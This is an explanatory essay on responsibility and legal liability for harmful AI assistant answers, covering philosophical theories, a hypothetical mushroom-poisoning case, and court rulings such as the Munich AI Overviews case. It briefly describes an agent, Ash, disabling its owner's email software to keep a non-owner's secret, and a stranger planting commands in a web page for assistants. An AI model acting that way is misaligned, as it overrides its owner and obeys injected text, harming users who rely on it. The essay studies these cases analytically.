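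"Who is responsible?" may mean "Who caused the illness?" All four parties helped cause it, because Anna would have stayed well if the club had not published its joke, if the hiker had asked a neutral question, if the deployer had kept the assistant off the open web, or if the developer's model had recognised the joke.

Someone is to blame only if they did wrong and have no good excuse. The club wrote for readers who would get the joke, and both companies may have taken reasonable care. The hiker is the most likely candidate for blame, because she knew the mushroom was poisonous and still fed it to a friend on the basis of one answer.

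Anna has also lost wages, and somebody may owe her compensation. That could be the deployer, even if it did nothing wrong, because it earns money from the app and can insure itself. The duty to prevent similar cases may fall on the developer if it can train the model to challenge such questions in every product.

Philosophers distinguish several kinds of responsibility. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) includes a duty to explain one's actions to other people. Anna might want an explanation from the deployer as well as money, and she could get either without the other.

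### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in 1980. When many people contribute to an organisation's decisions, it is hard even in principle to identify who is responsible for the results. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that many people also contribute to an assistant's answer. *The Conscience Fallacy* adds that a model combines the work of many contributors into one artifact, so nobody can trace a refusal to a single author.

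Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, argues that ordinary standards can still assign responsibility in many of these cases. A person is responsible for an outcome if her actions helped cause it and she did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Applying these standards mostly means rejecting bad excuses, such as "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." If that excused one person, it would excuse all the others, and nobody would be responsible. Thompson therefore counts an action as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome had no other sufficient action been present. By this standard, a page that misleads an assistant is a cause even if a second page with the same joke would have misled it anyway.

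Ignorance is often a poor excuse too. An executive need not have foreseen a particular mistake to be responsible for it, only that mistakes of that kind were probable. Google's AI search summaries have already repeated jokes about eating rocks and putting glue on pizza as if they were advice, so a deployer can hardly say that nobody could have expected this kind of mistake.

Thompson concedes that these standards have a limit. Individual faults may be small compared with the harm, so blaming everyone in proportion to their fault still leaves much of the harm unaccounted for.

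### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias reached a more pessimistic conclusion about machines that learn. Normally the operator is responsible when a machine works as specified, and the manufacturer when it does not. This is fair because the operating manual describes what the machine will do, which gives the operator control. A machine that changes its own rules during use has no such manual.

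In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that learns from traffic in an office tower makes an executive wait half an hour and miss an important meeting. Its maker could not have predicted this. Even knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance would not have given the maker control over what this one did. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

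Language models fit this argument imperfectly because they normally don't change between conversations. But Matthias also held that as a designer loses influence over a machine, the machine's surroundings gain it, and an assistant takes in new text from its surroundings with every question.

*Governing AI Agents* (2025) warns that if liability depended on blame, designers and operators could escape liability by pointing to an agent's autonomy, and could even benefit from failing to control their programs. This is a good reason to separate repair from blame, though it doesn't show that anyone was to blame.

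A second objection is that Matthias looked for control in the wrong place. The developer could not have predicted the answer about boiling, but it had full control over its decision to release a model that it knew would sometimes repeat jokes. Matthias allows for this in a footnote, accepting that the lift's maker might be responsible for selling it without properly advertising the dangers.

Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, call general conclusions about missing responsibility "too quick". In later work, they distinguish a void, in which nobody is responsible for an outcome, from fragmentation, in which different people are responsible for different features of it. Anna's case looks fragmented. The deployer is responsible for choosing the sources, and the hiker for serving the meal.

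Santoni de Sio and Mecacci take a middle position. They argue that bureaucracies produced gaps in blame long before machines could learn, but that AI worsens the problem by making decisions harder to explain. They also warn against treating one legal or technical fix as a complete solution. A compensation fund, for example, could pay Anna's wages without giving anyone a reason to fix the app.

### Closing the gap in advance

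Thompson proposes assigning responsibility before the next failure. An organisation studies what went wrong, then names particular people to monitor its structure and make or recommend changes. If those people neglect this duty, everyone knows whom to blame, even when the next disaster has many causes. The overseers have to be independent and well informed, but these requirements can conflict because the best information often comes from friends inside the organisation.

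The hiking app's maker could name one employee to approve the sources for questions about eating wild plants and to review every reported illness. *LAAF* (2026), a survey of accountability for language models, finds that deployments routinely lack a named accountable person, a record of how the system produced an output, and a defined process for correcting errors. The employee would also need saved copies of the question and the page, because without them nobody could rerun Anna's case to find out what the answer depended on.

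Giving an employee this job helps more with preventing failures than with assigning blame. She is responsible if she neglects it, but if she does it well and a new kind of joke still gets through, it may be that nobody was at fault.

### The cheapest cost avoider

Guido Calabresi, a founder of the economic analysis of law, proposed a way to allocate losses without first finding fault. As Pardolesi and Tassone explain in *Guido Calabresi on Torts*, he wanted to minimise the total cost of accidents, including the cost of avoiding them, of spreading the losses and of running the system. The loss should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party best placed to compare the cost of an accident with the cost of preventing it and to act on the result. A precaution is worth taking if

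B < P × L

where B is its cost, P is the probability of the accident it would prevent, and L is the loss.

In an invented example, each app built on a certain model causes two mushroom poisonings a year, each costing $10,000. Any one of three measures would prevent them all. Users ask each app 50,000 mushroom questions a year, and checking an answer takes a dollar's worth of time.

| Annual cost | One app | 100 apps |
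|---|---|---|
| Poisonings, if nobody acts | $20,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Deployers restrict mushroom answers to checked field guides | $4,000 | $400,000 |
| Developer trains the model to challenge such questions | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Users check every answer | $50,000 | $5,000,000 |

If only one app uses the model, only the deployer's measure costs less than the harm. Once there are more than 75 apps, the developer becomes the cheapest avoider, because it pays for the training once while each deployer pays separately. The cheapest avoider therefore depends on how widely companies use the model, even though Anna's illness is the same in every case.

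In practice, safety measures overlap and each prevents only part of the harm, so the best response may combine several. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that when several parties can each reduce a risk, a rule under which one of them bears no loss encourages that party to invest too little in safety.

Often nobody knows who the cheapest avoider is. For such cases, Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, recommend placing the cost on whoever can most cheaply bargain to correct the allocation if it is wrong. This favours placing it on the deployer, which already has a contract with the developer and can pay for improvements or switch models. The mushroom club has no contract with anyone involved. However, a small deployer that rents its model from a very large developer may have little bargaining power.

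Calabresi and Melamed also hold that efficiency is only one consideration, alongside the distribution of wealth and other reasons of justice. Few people would conclude that Anna, who never used the app, should bear the loss, even if refusing wild mushrooms would be the easiest precaution. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), which examines real incidents, finds that the benefits go mostly to people who interact with the systems, while many of the most serious harms fall on people who don't.

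### The case for each party

The table applies three tests to everyone who might have a duty to prevent such failures.

| Party | Control | Foreseeability | Cost of prevention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model, in every product | Kinds of mistake, seldom the particular case | High, but one change serves all products |
| Deployer | Sources, tools, instructions and choice of model | Good within the product's subject | Low for one product |
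| User | The question and what she does with the answer | Poor without expertise or a warning | Small per answer, large in total |
| Page author | The page | Poor for a joke, better after a complaint | Almost nothing for a label |
| Attacker | The planted text | Complete, since he intends the harm | Nothing, since he need only stop |

The developer's reach is the strongest argument for giving it the duty, because better training also protects the customers of small firms that have no safety staff. In the survey reported in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), participants often considered AI companies both best placed to address harms and most responsible for doing so because "They built it", although 29.5% thought the task should not belong to a single party. But the developer does not choose each product's sources, and it can't test every combination its customers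 create.

The argument for holding the deployer responsible is that it created the combination, profits from it, and can most easily test the finished assistant. A deployer may reply that it rents a model it cannot inspect. That is a fair defence against blame for a flaw hidden in the model, but a weaker defence of the decision to let the model answer questions about poisonous mushrooms from any page on the web. *The Ethics of Prompt Engineering* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about institutions that use a model's outputs in important work without a way to verify them.

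The case for holding the user responsible is that they asked the question and had the last chance to prevent the harm. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the end user final responsibility for choosing to use the chain of services, though it also gives the agent a duty to shield the user from harm. The case is strongest when the user frames a request deceptively or ignores evidence against the answer, but it is weak when people consult an assistant because they lack the knowledge to check its answers. In the medical trial by Bean and colleagues, participants picked out the correct suggestions only slightly better than chance.

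Blaming the last person in the chain can also protect the companies behind the system. *The Conscience Fallacy* discusses what Elish calls the "moral crumple zone", in which a human operator with limited control over an automated system takes the blame for its failures. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* similarly objects that present arrangements expose to blame the supervisor who approves an agent's last step, but not the designer of the retrieval or memory layer that caused the error.

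The false claim came from the mushroom club's page, which the club could easily have labelled as a joke. But the club was writing for people, and satire would become risky to publish if authors had to anticipate every misreading by software. Once somebody tells the club about Anna, leaving the page unlabelled would be harder to excuse, though a label helps only if it reaches the model and affects its answer.

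### How an attacker, a warning or open release changes the answer

Suppose the page was not a joke, and a stranger had planted a command in it telling assistants to recommend three boils. Most of the blame then shifts to the stranger. Getting him to repair the harm is harder, because he may be anonymous or unable to pay. He also will not prevent the next case, but the deployer still can. Researchers have described such attacks since 2023, so by Thompson's standard the deployer should have expected them. A new method of attack would give the deployer a better excuse, but only until it learned of the method.

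Warnings also vary in how much responsibility they shift to the user. For Matthias, a manual passes control to the operator by specifying what the machine will do. A notice that the assistant "can make mistakes" doesn't do this, because it gives the hiker no way to tell which answers are wrong. If the app had told her that its answer came from a humour page and that nobody should eat the mushroom, she would deserve much more of the blame for serving it. For agents, *Delegation Rights* (2026) similarly makes account holders responsible when they knowingly override required warnings.

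Even after a specific warning, the deployer still has part of the duty to prevent harm, because it can foresee that some users will ignore the warning. Declining to answer might work better and have little downside. A warning to the hiker also doesn't weaken Anna's claim to redress, since she never saw it.

A developer that releases a model openly, for anyone to download, cannot watch how others use their copies or correct those copies later. Matthias describes agents acting outside their creator's "observation horizon", where the creator may learn of a fault too late to intervene. Responsibility for preventing failures day to day then falls to whoever runs the copy. They can also retrain it, and the developer has a good excuse for changes that others make.

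The developer still controls the release and can foresee common kinds of misuse and error. Testing before publication costs about the same whether or not the developer can see how the copies are used later. Because it can't recall them, it has more reason to test thoroughly before release.

### Who was at fault for Ash's email?

*Agents of Chaos* discusses who was responsible when the agent Ash disabled its own email software to keep a non-owner's secret. Shapira and colleagues list five parties who might be at fault: the non-owner who made the request, the agent, the owner who had not configured access controls, the OpenClaw developers who gave agents unrestricted access to the command line, and the company that trained the model. They do not choose among the five, and they conclude that under current designs responsibility can be neither clearly attributed nor enforced.

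Separating the four meanings helps a little. All five helped cause the failure, but Shapira and colleagues reserve "responsibility" for people and institutions. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, another agent put Ash on a list of "arrests" for credential theft, but this didn't restore the owner's email or make a repeat less likely.

Outside an experiment, the non-owner would deserve much of the blame, since she pressed for a drastic step on someone else's account. But in the study, she was a researcher whose job was to look for weaknesses. The repair only required the owner to reinstall the email software.

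OpenClaw's developers seem best placed to prevent a repeat. They may never see a failure, because owners run the software themselves, but they could make the software ask its owner by default before running any destructive command. This would protect everyone who installed it, and an owner who turned the check off would take on more of the responsibility.

Shapira and colleagues ask builders and deployers to state what human oversight exists or ought to exist, what it can plausibly achieve, and which failures remain possible. That information would give an owner something closer to Matthias's operating manual.

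### Where people put the blame

People's judgements may differ from any of these arguments. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors. Each read two of four invented stories, such as one about lost business data, and divided the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. The researchers then told participants that an AI system cannot bear fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

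Participants generally gave at least as much fault to the party they thought had more of the obligation and capacity to prevent the harm. They did so in 84% of comparisons between two parties, against 58% if the shares of fault were shuffled at random.

About 36% of participants assigned some fault to the AI system in at least one story. For a story about a leaked manuscript, three of them first assigned identical shares of fault, including 15% to the AI system, then redistributed that 15% in different ways.

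| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| One participant's second answer | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Another's | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| The third's | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI system, 71 (73%) gave a noticeably larger share to the victim, the user or both the second time. That count includes people who scaled up the remaining shares in proportion, as the middle participant did. After allowing for such scaling, 26 of 95 answers (27%) still showed an increase. The 73% figure is worrying only if the deployer should take on all of its system's fault, a position that Nguyen and colleagues use for comparison without fully endorsing it. Increases beyond proportional scaling are harder to justify, because learning that a machine cannot bear fault is no evidence against the victim.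 However, some participants may have just reconsidered the story, and the experiment had no group that answered twice without the new instruction to rule this out.

If compensation is reduced in proportion to the victim's share of fault, the third participant's second answer would cost someone with a $100,000 loss another $15,000.

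## How courts and laws assign liability

The jurors in that experiment judged invented stories, but courts have begun to decide real cases. In May 2026, a regional court in Munich ordered Google to stop showing accusations that had appeared in its AI Overviews but not on any of the web pages the Overviews linked to (LG München I, 2026). No person had written the accusations, so the court had to decide whose statements they were.

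### The Munich searches

Google's search box suggested adding the German word for "scam" when people typed "Verlagshaus24", the name of a Munich publisher's online shop. On January 20, 2026, a search for both terms produced an overview that began with "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious business practices. It linked the publisher and its subsidiary to companies with a reputation for "subscription traps", accused them of changing names to cover their tracks, and advised readers not to pay unjustified bills. On January 26, another search produced a similar text, which also said that the shop charged people for "Premium Gold packages" after phone calls that many of them could not remember.

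The publishers supplied a sworn statement that they had no connection with those companies, and Google offered no substantial evidence against it. Both overviews cited a law firm's warning about another business, but the warning did not mention the publishers, and none of the other linked pages connected them to those companies. The model had apparently merged facts about different companies, much as Copilot seems to have done with the journalist Martin Bernklau.

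The publishers' lawyers complained by letter and email on February 2. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address, so the lawyers used its online form. A search on February 10 still produced much the same accusations, and on February 24 Google asked for more information. Later overviews were different and included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

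### Why the court treated the overview as Google's own statement

German law lets a person or company demand an end to a violation of its rights even if nobody was at fault. What a defendant must do depends on its role. Someone who makes an unlawful statement is directly liable for it. A search engine that lists links to other people's statements normally has to act only after someone points out an obvious violation, under a 2018 ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice. Google claimed this protection for its overviews. The Munich court rejected the claim for these reasons:

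1. Search engines have limited liability because they help people find what others have written, cannot check every page in advance, and are essential for using the web.
2. An overview does more than help people find pages. This one answered the question in its own words, arranged the material under its own headings and gave advice.
3. Above all, it contained claims that none of the linked pages made.
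4. Google chose to offer the feature, and only Google can influence the algorithms behind it.
5. The overview was therefore Google's own content, and Google was directly liable for it.
6. The reasons for limited liability do not apply, because Google can compare an overview with its sources without contacting their authors, and people can search the web without overviews.

Google also cited a 2013 ruling that limited its duties over autocomplete suggestions. The court replied that a suggestion only helps the user form a question, while an overview gives an answer. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*, considers the falsehood ordinary but the court's theory of liability unusual.

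The court was also concerned that the publishers would otherwise have nobody to sue. The owners of the linked pages had never made the accusations, so no court could order them to stop. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, victims would have no remedy against false claims that take investigation to disprove. The court therefore held the company that offered the combined answer responsible for it, whoever had written the underlying pages.

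### Why links to the sources did not protect Google

Google argued at the hearing that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court replied that a speaker is still liable for a false statement even if further reading would disprove it. Under existing German press law, a publisher likewise cannot excuse a complete claim in a front-page headline by pointing to an article inside the paper. The court found that the overview also made complete claims and gave no sign that they might be unreliable. It added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to check every link.

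According to TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries*, Google's AI overviews now end with a small grey note that AI responses may include mistakes. The judgment does not make clear whether the note was there in January. TCI Law doubts that such an inconspicuous note would change the result and suggests a prominent warning at the start.

TCI Law also asks how Google could prevent false statements before anyone complains. The safest method would be to say nothing negative about any person or company, but the assistant would then be useless to someone asking whether an email is a scam. This is a serious objection to a duty to get every answer right the first time, though the judgment does not clearly impose one. The court left open whether Google's duty to check an overview might begin only after a complaint, because the publishers had already complained. Once Google receives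 a complaint, it has to check the overview against its sources even if the violation is not obvious.

The remedy also limits the burden, because the publishers asked for an order to stop, not for compensation. Under German law, a defendant normally has to pay damages for such a violation only if it was at fault. The court therefore decided who had to prevent a repeat, but not who was at fault.

### What the order covers

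The court treated the supposed link to the other companies as an untrue factual claim, and the statement that the publisher was known for dubious practices as an opinion. German law protects even unfounded opinions, but this one relied on the false link. The court also gave less weight to Google's freedom of expression because an algorithm had produced the opinion and it did not express anyone's conviction.

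For other accusations, Google pointed to online customer reviews that complained of undelivered subscriptions and poor service. But accusations such as ignoring letters and failing to unlock paid content could seriously damage the publishers' reputation, so Google had to provide evidence that they were true. The court held that reviews by unknown users were not enough. Because Google lost on some accusations by failing to support them, the order does not establish that every accusation was false.

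The publishers lost on two points. The court considered the statement that they worked with a debt collector less damaging, so the publishers had to show that it was untrue, and they failed to do so. They also sought to ban the claim that they sold subscriptions in a dubious way and collected debts, but the court held that neither overview contained it. This is puzzling because the January 20 overview, as reproduced in the judgment, ends with nearly the same words about "a known scheme". The court may have read those words as describing the scheme rather than the publishers.

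Google can be fined up to €250,000 each time it violates the order. It had argued that the order was unnecessary because the texts no longer appeared. The court disagreed because Google had not signed a promise backed by a penalty and could not rule out that its algorithms would produce the same accusations again. Since an assistant's output varies, one harmless answer was not enough to show that later answers would be safe, and this counted against the company.

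The order is a preliminary injunction, which a court grants quickly on provisional evidence. TCI Law explains that full proceedings must follow unless Google accepts the decision as final. Google said in June that it would appeal (Connor, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*). The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable* quotes the company as saying the case concerned "specific and narrow errors", not how overviews work in general. Google had one month to file the appeal, and TCI Law reports that it is not known whether Google did so.

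### When the summary matches its sources

Four days after the Munich ruling, LG Berlin II (2026) decided a case about AI Overviews and Google's AI Mode, which also answers searches with generated text. A perfume distributor objected that these answers named its brands alongside cheaper "scent twins" and linked to shops selling the twins. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) reports that the court found no trademark violation by Google, reasoning that users would see the texts as a way of presenting search results, that Google sold no perfume, and that a link supported each statement.

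The Decoder describes this as the opposite of the Munich ruling, but SKW Schwarz, a law firm, argues more convincingly that the two need not conflict. Under trademark law, the question is whether Google used the brand names in its own advertising, which is separate from whether it made a false accusation. The perfume answers also stayed close to their sources, unlike the overviews about the publishers.

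The two rulings leave it unclear what happens when an overview accurately repeats a false claim from a web page. The Munich court's main reason, that the accusations appeared in none of the sources, would not apply, but its point about Google's own wording and structure still would. The person harmed could also sue the page's author, so the gap that worried the court would be smaller.

A Frankfurt court had considered Google's liability for AI Overviews earlier, in September 2025. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* reports that the court accepted in principle that an incorrect overview could be unlawful, but dismissed the case because the overview in question was not false.

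### Air Canada's chatbot

A Canadian case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), had already tested whether a company whose chatbot gives a wrong answer can rely on correct information elsewhere on its website. Jake Moffatt, who brought the case to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, booked a flight in November 2022 after a grandmother's death. The airline's chatbot told Moffatt to buy a ticket and apply within 90 days for its reduced bereavement fare. The answer linked to a page explaining that the airline did not grant the discount after travel, but Moffatt did not open the link, according to Lerners, a Canadian law firm.

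Moffatt claimed C$880, the difference between the two fares. Law360's *Court rejects Air Canada's remarkable denial of liability* reports that the airline in effect argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument. *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (Thompson, 2024) reports that the tribunal found the airline owed the chatbot's users a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

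According to Business Law Today, the tribunal also held that customers need not check one part of a website against another. The Munich court later took a similar view of Google's links. Air Canada's position was weaker in one respect than that of a company that draws on the open web, because it controlled both the chatbot and the correct page. A company that uses other people's pages cannot correct them, though it can choose which ones its assistant uses.

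The case is weaker evidence about language models than its frequent use in discussions of AI suggests. Mondaq's *Moffatt v Air Canada* quotes the tribunal's description of the chatbot as an "automated system", a term that would also cover a program that selects from prepared replies. Moffatt used the chatbot in the month ChatGPT came out, so it was more likely an older kind. The decision does not establish that a language model was involved, and its reasoning does not depend on one. It also came from a small-claims tribunal, whose decisions do not bind courts.

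### Section 230 in the United States

American courts start with a question much like the one in Munich. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents them from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information "provided by another information content provider". If a reader posts a defamatory comment on a newspaper's website, the person defamed can generally sue the reader but not the newspaper.

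An assistant's answer is harder to classify under Section 230, which defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information. A company whose assistant invents a link between two businesses seems to meet that definition, because the link came from no one else. But the statute also covers tools that "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", and an assistant digests web pages when it summarizes them. That argument is strongest for a close summary and weakens as the answer departs from its sources, until it is weakest for a claim that appears in none of them. If courts accepted this argument, Section 230 would protect an overview that repeated satire about eating rocks, but not one that invented an accusation.

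At the Supreme Court's 2023 hearing of *Gonzalez v. Google*, a case about video recommendations, Justice Neil Gorsuch supposed that AI-written poetry and polemics go beyond digesting content and so fall outside the protection. His remark was not a ruling, and it leaves the status of summaries unclear.

Even without Section 230, a person who sues for defamation normally has to prove fault. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, ChatGPT falsely told a journalist who had asked about a legal complaint that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. It found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact, partly because of ChatGPT's warnings, and that Walters had not shown negligence. The warnings mattered more here than links did in Munich, but the audiences also differed. The journalist had good reason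 to doubt the answer and soon discovered it was false, while anybody who searched for the German shop might have seen the overview.

Two lawsuits from 2025 concern text generated by Google's AI. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, alleged that an AI Overview falsely stated that the state's attorney general was suing it. The activist Robby Starbuck alleged that Google's models generated false claims that he had committed serious crimes. Wolf River's complaint is closer to the Munich case because it concerns a summary that people saw above ordinary search results.

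### The European Union's product liability rules

The rulings so far concern harm to reputation and financial loss. For physical injury, such as Anna's mushroom poisoning, the European Union has a new Product Liability Directive. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after that date.

The directive makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products, even without proof of fault, and it expressly treats software as a product. The hiking app's maker would be the manufacturer of the assistant. The model's developer could also be liable, as the manufacturer of a component, if the defect lay in the model. If both companies were liable, Anna could claim her full loss from either and leave them to divide the cost. Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers supply it outside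 a commercial activity.

Several provisions suit products that change or depend on their surroundings:

- A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect did not exist when it released the product. It loses this defence if the defect came from a software update under its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety.
- In deciding whether a product is defective, a court must consider its ability to learn after release and the foreseeable effects of other products used with it.
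- A manufacturer's liability to the victim does not shrink because a third party also contributed to the harm. The directive gives the example of someone who exploits a weakness in a product's security, which resembles a planted command.
- If the technology makes a defect or its effect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it once the victim has shown that it is likely.

Under the rule on third parties, the hiker's decision to serve the mushroom would not reduce the companies' liability to Anna. If the hiker had eaten it herself, a court could reduce her compensation because of her own carelessness.

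Anna would still have to show that the app was defective, and the directive's preamble states that information is not a product. In a 2021 case under the old rules, a reader suffered a skin reaction after an Austrian newspaper mistakenly advised applying grated horseradish to the skin for hours instead of minutes. The EU's Court of Justice held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

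The app's maker could argue that "boil it three times" is also only information. Anna could reply that a newspaper publishes advice written by a person, while the app produces the advice itself, so a dangerous answer is a failure in how the product works. The new directive strengthens her argument because it covers software, but the exclusion of information makes the outcome uncertain. Her case would be easier if an agent caused physical damage through a device, because she would not have to argue about advice.

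The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of personal data files. It does not cover damage that is only reputational or financial. Only individuals can claim, so the Munich publishers could not have used it.

### The AI Act divides duties, not compensation

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets out what companies must do before and after they release AI systems. In the Act's terms, a "provider" develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. A "deployer" is an organisation that uses a system in its work. The maker of the hiking app would be a provider of the assistant, and the company that rents it the model would be a provider of a general-purpose model. A hiking club that used the app to answer its members' questions would be a deployer.

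The Act gives model providers and app makers separate duties. A model's provider must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do. Providers of the most powerful models must also test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. An app's maker must make sure users know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Stricter duties apply to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as some used in hiring or medical devices. A company that substantially modifies a high-risk system can take over its provider's duties.

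This division entitles the app's maker to information about the model but does not entitle Anna to compensation. LG München I held that the Act lets people in the publishers' position only complain to a market regulator, though they can also bring any claims other laws allow. The court still used the Act's term "provider" when it attributed the overview to Google. A separate proposed AI liability directive would have made compensation claims easier to prove, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025.

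### How each set of rules treats an answer that nobody wrote

The table compares what these rules do when an answer combines a model's output with other people's text.

| Rules | What they cover | Who answers | Is fault needed? | Role of outside text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munich ruling | Reputation | Company offering the overview | No, for an order to stop | No defence if the overview goes beyond it |
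| *Moffatt* | Loss from relying on wrong advice | Company whose website gave it | Yes | A correct page elsewhere was no defence |
| US defamation law and Section 230 | Reputation | Anyone who helped create the statement | Normally yes | Protects the service if the statement came wholly from others |
| Product Liability Directive | Injury, private property, personal data | Makers of the product and its defective parts | No, but the product must be defective | Does not reduce the makers' liability |
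| AI Act | Safety and transparency duties | Each company for its own duties | No compensation claim | Depends on the duty |

Under both the Munich ruling and Section 230, liability depends heavily on whether the harmful claim came from the sources or first appeared in the answer. This distinction works well for the merged companies but poorly for an answer that leaves something out. Suppose a page recommends a mushroom only after a safety test, and the assistant repeats the recommendation without the test. Every word of the answer might come from the page, even though the assistant made the advice dangerous by omitting the test. To hold the company liable, a court would have to treat the omission as the company's own contribution, as German press law can do with a headline that is misleading when read without its article.

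The directive avoids this problem because liability under it depends on whether the product was as safe as people could expect, not on who wrote the words. A court could examine the combination of model, page and question directly. But Anna would first have to persuade the court that advice from an app falls under the directive.
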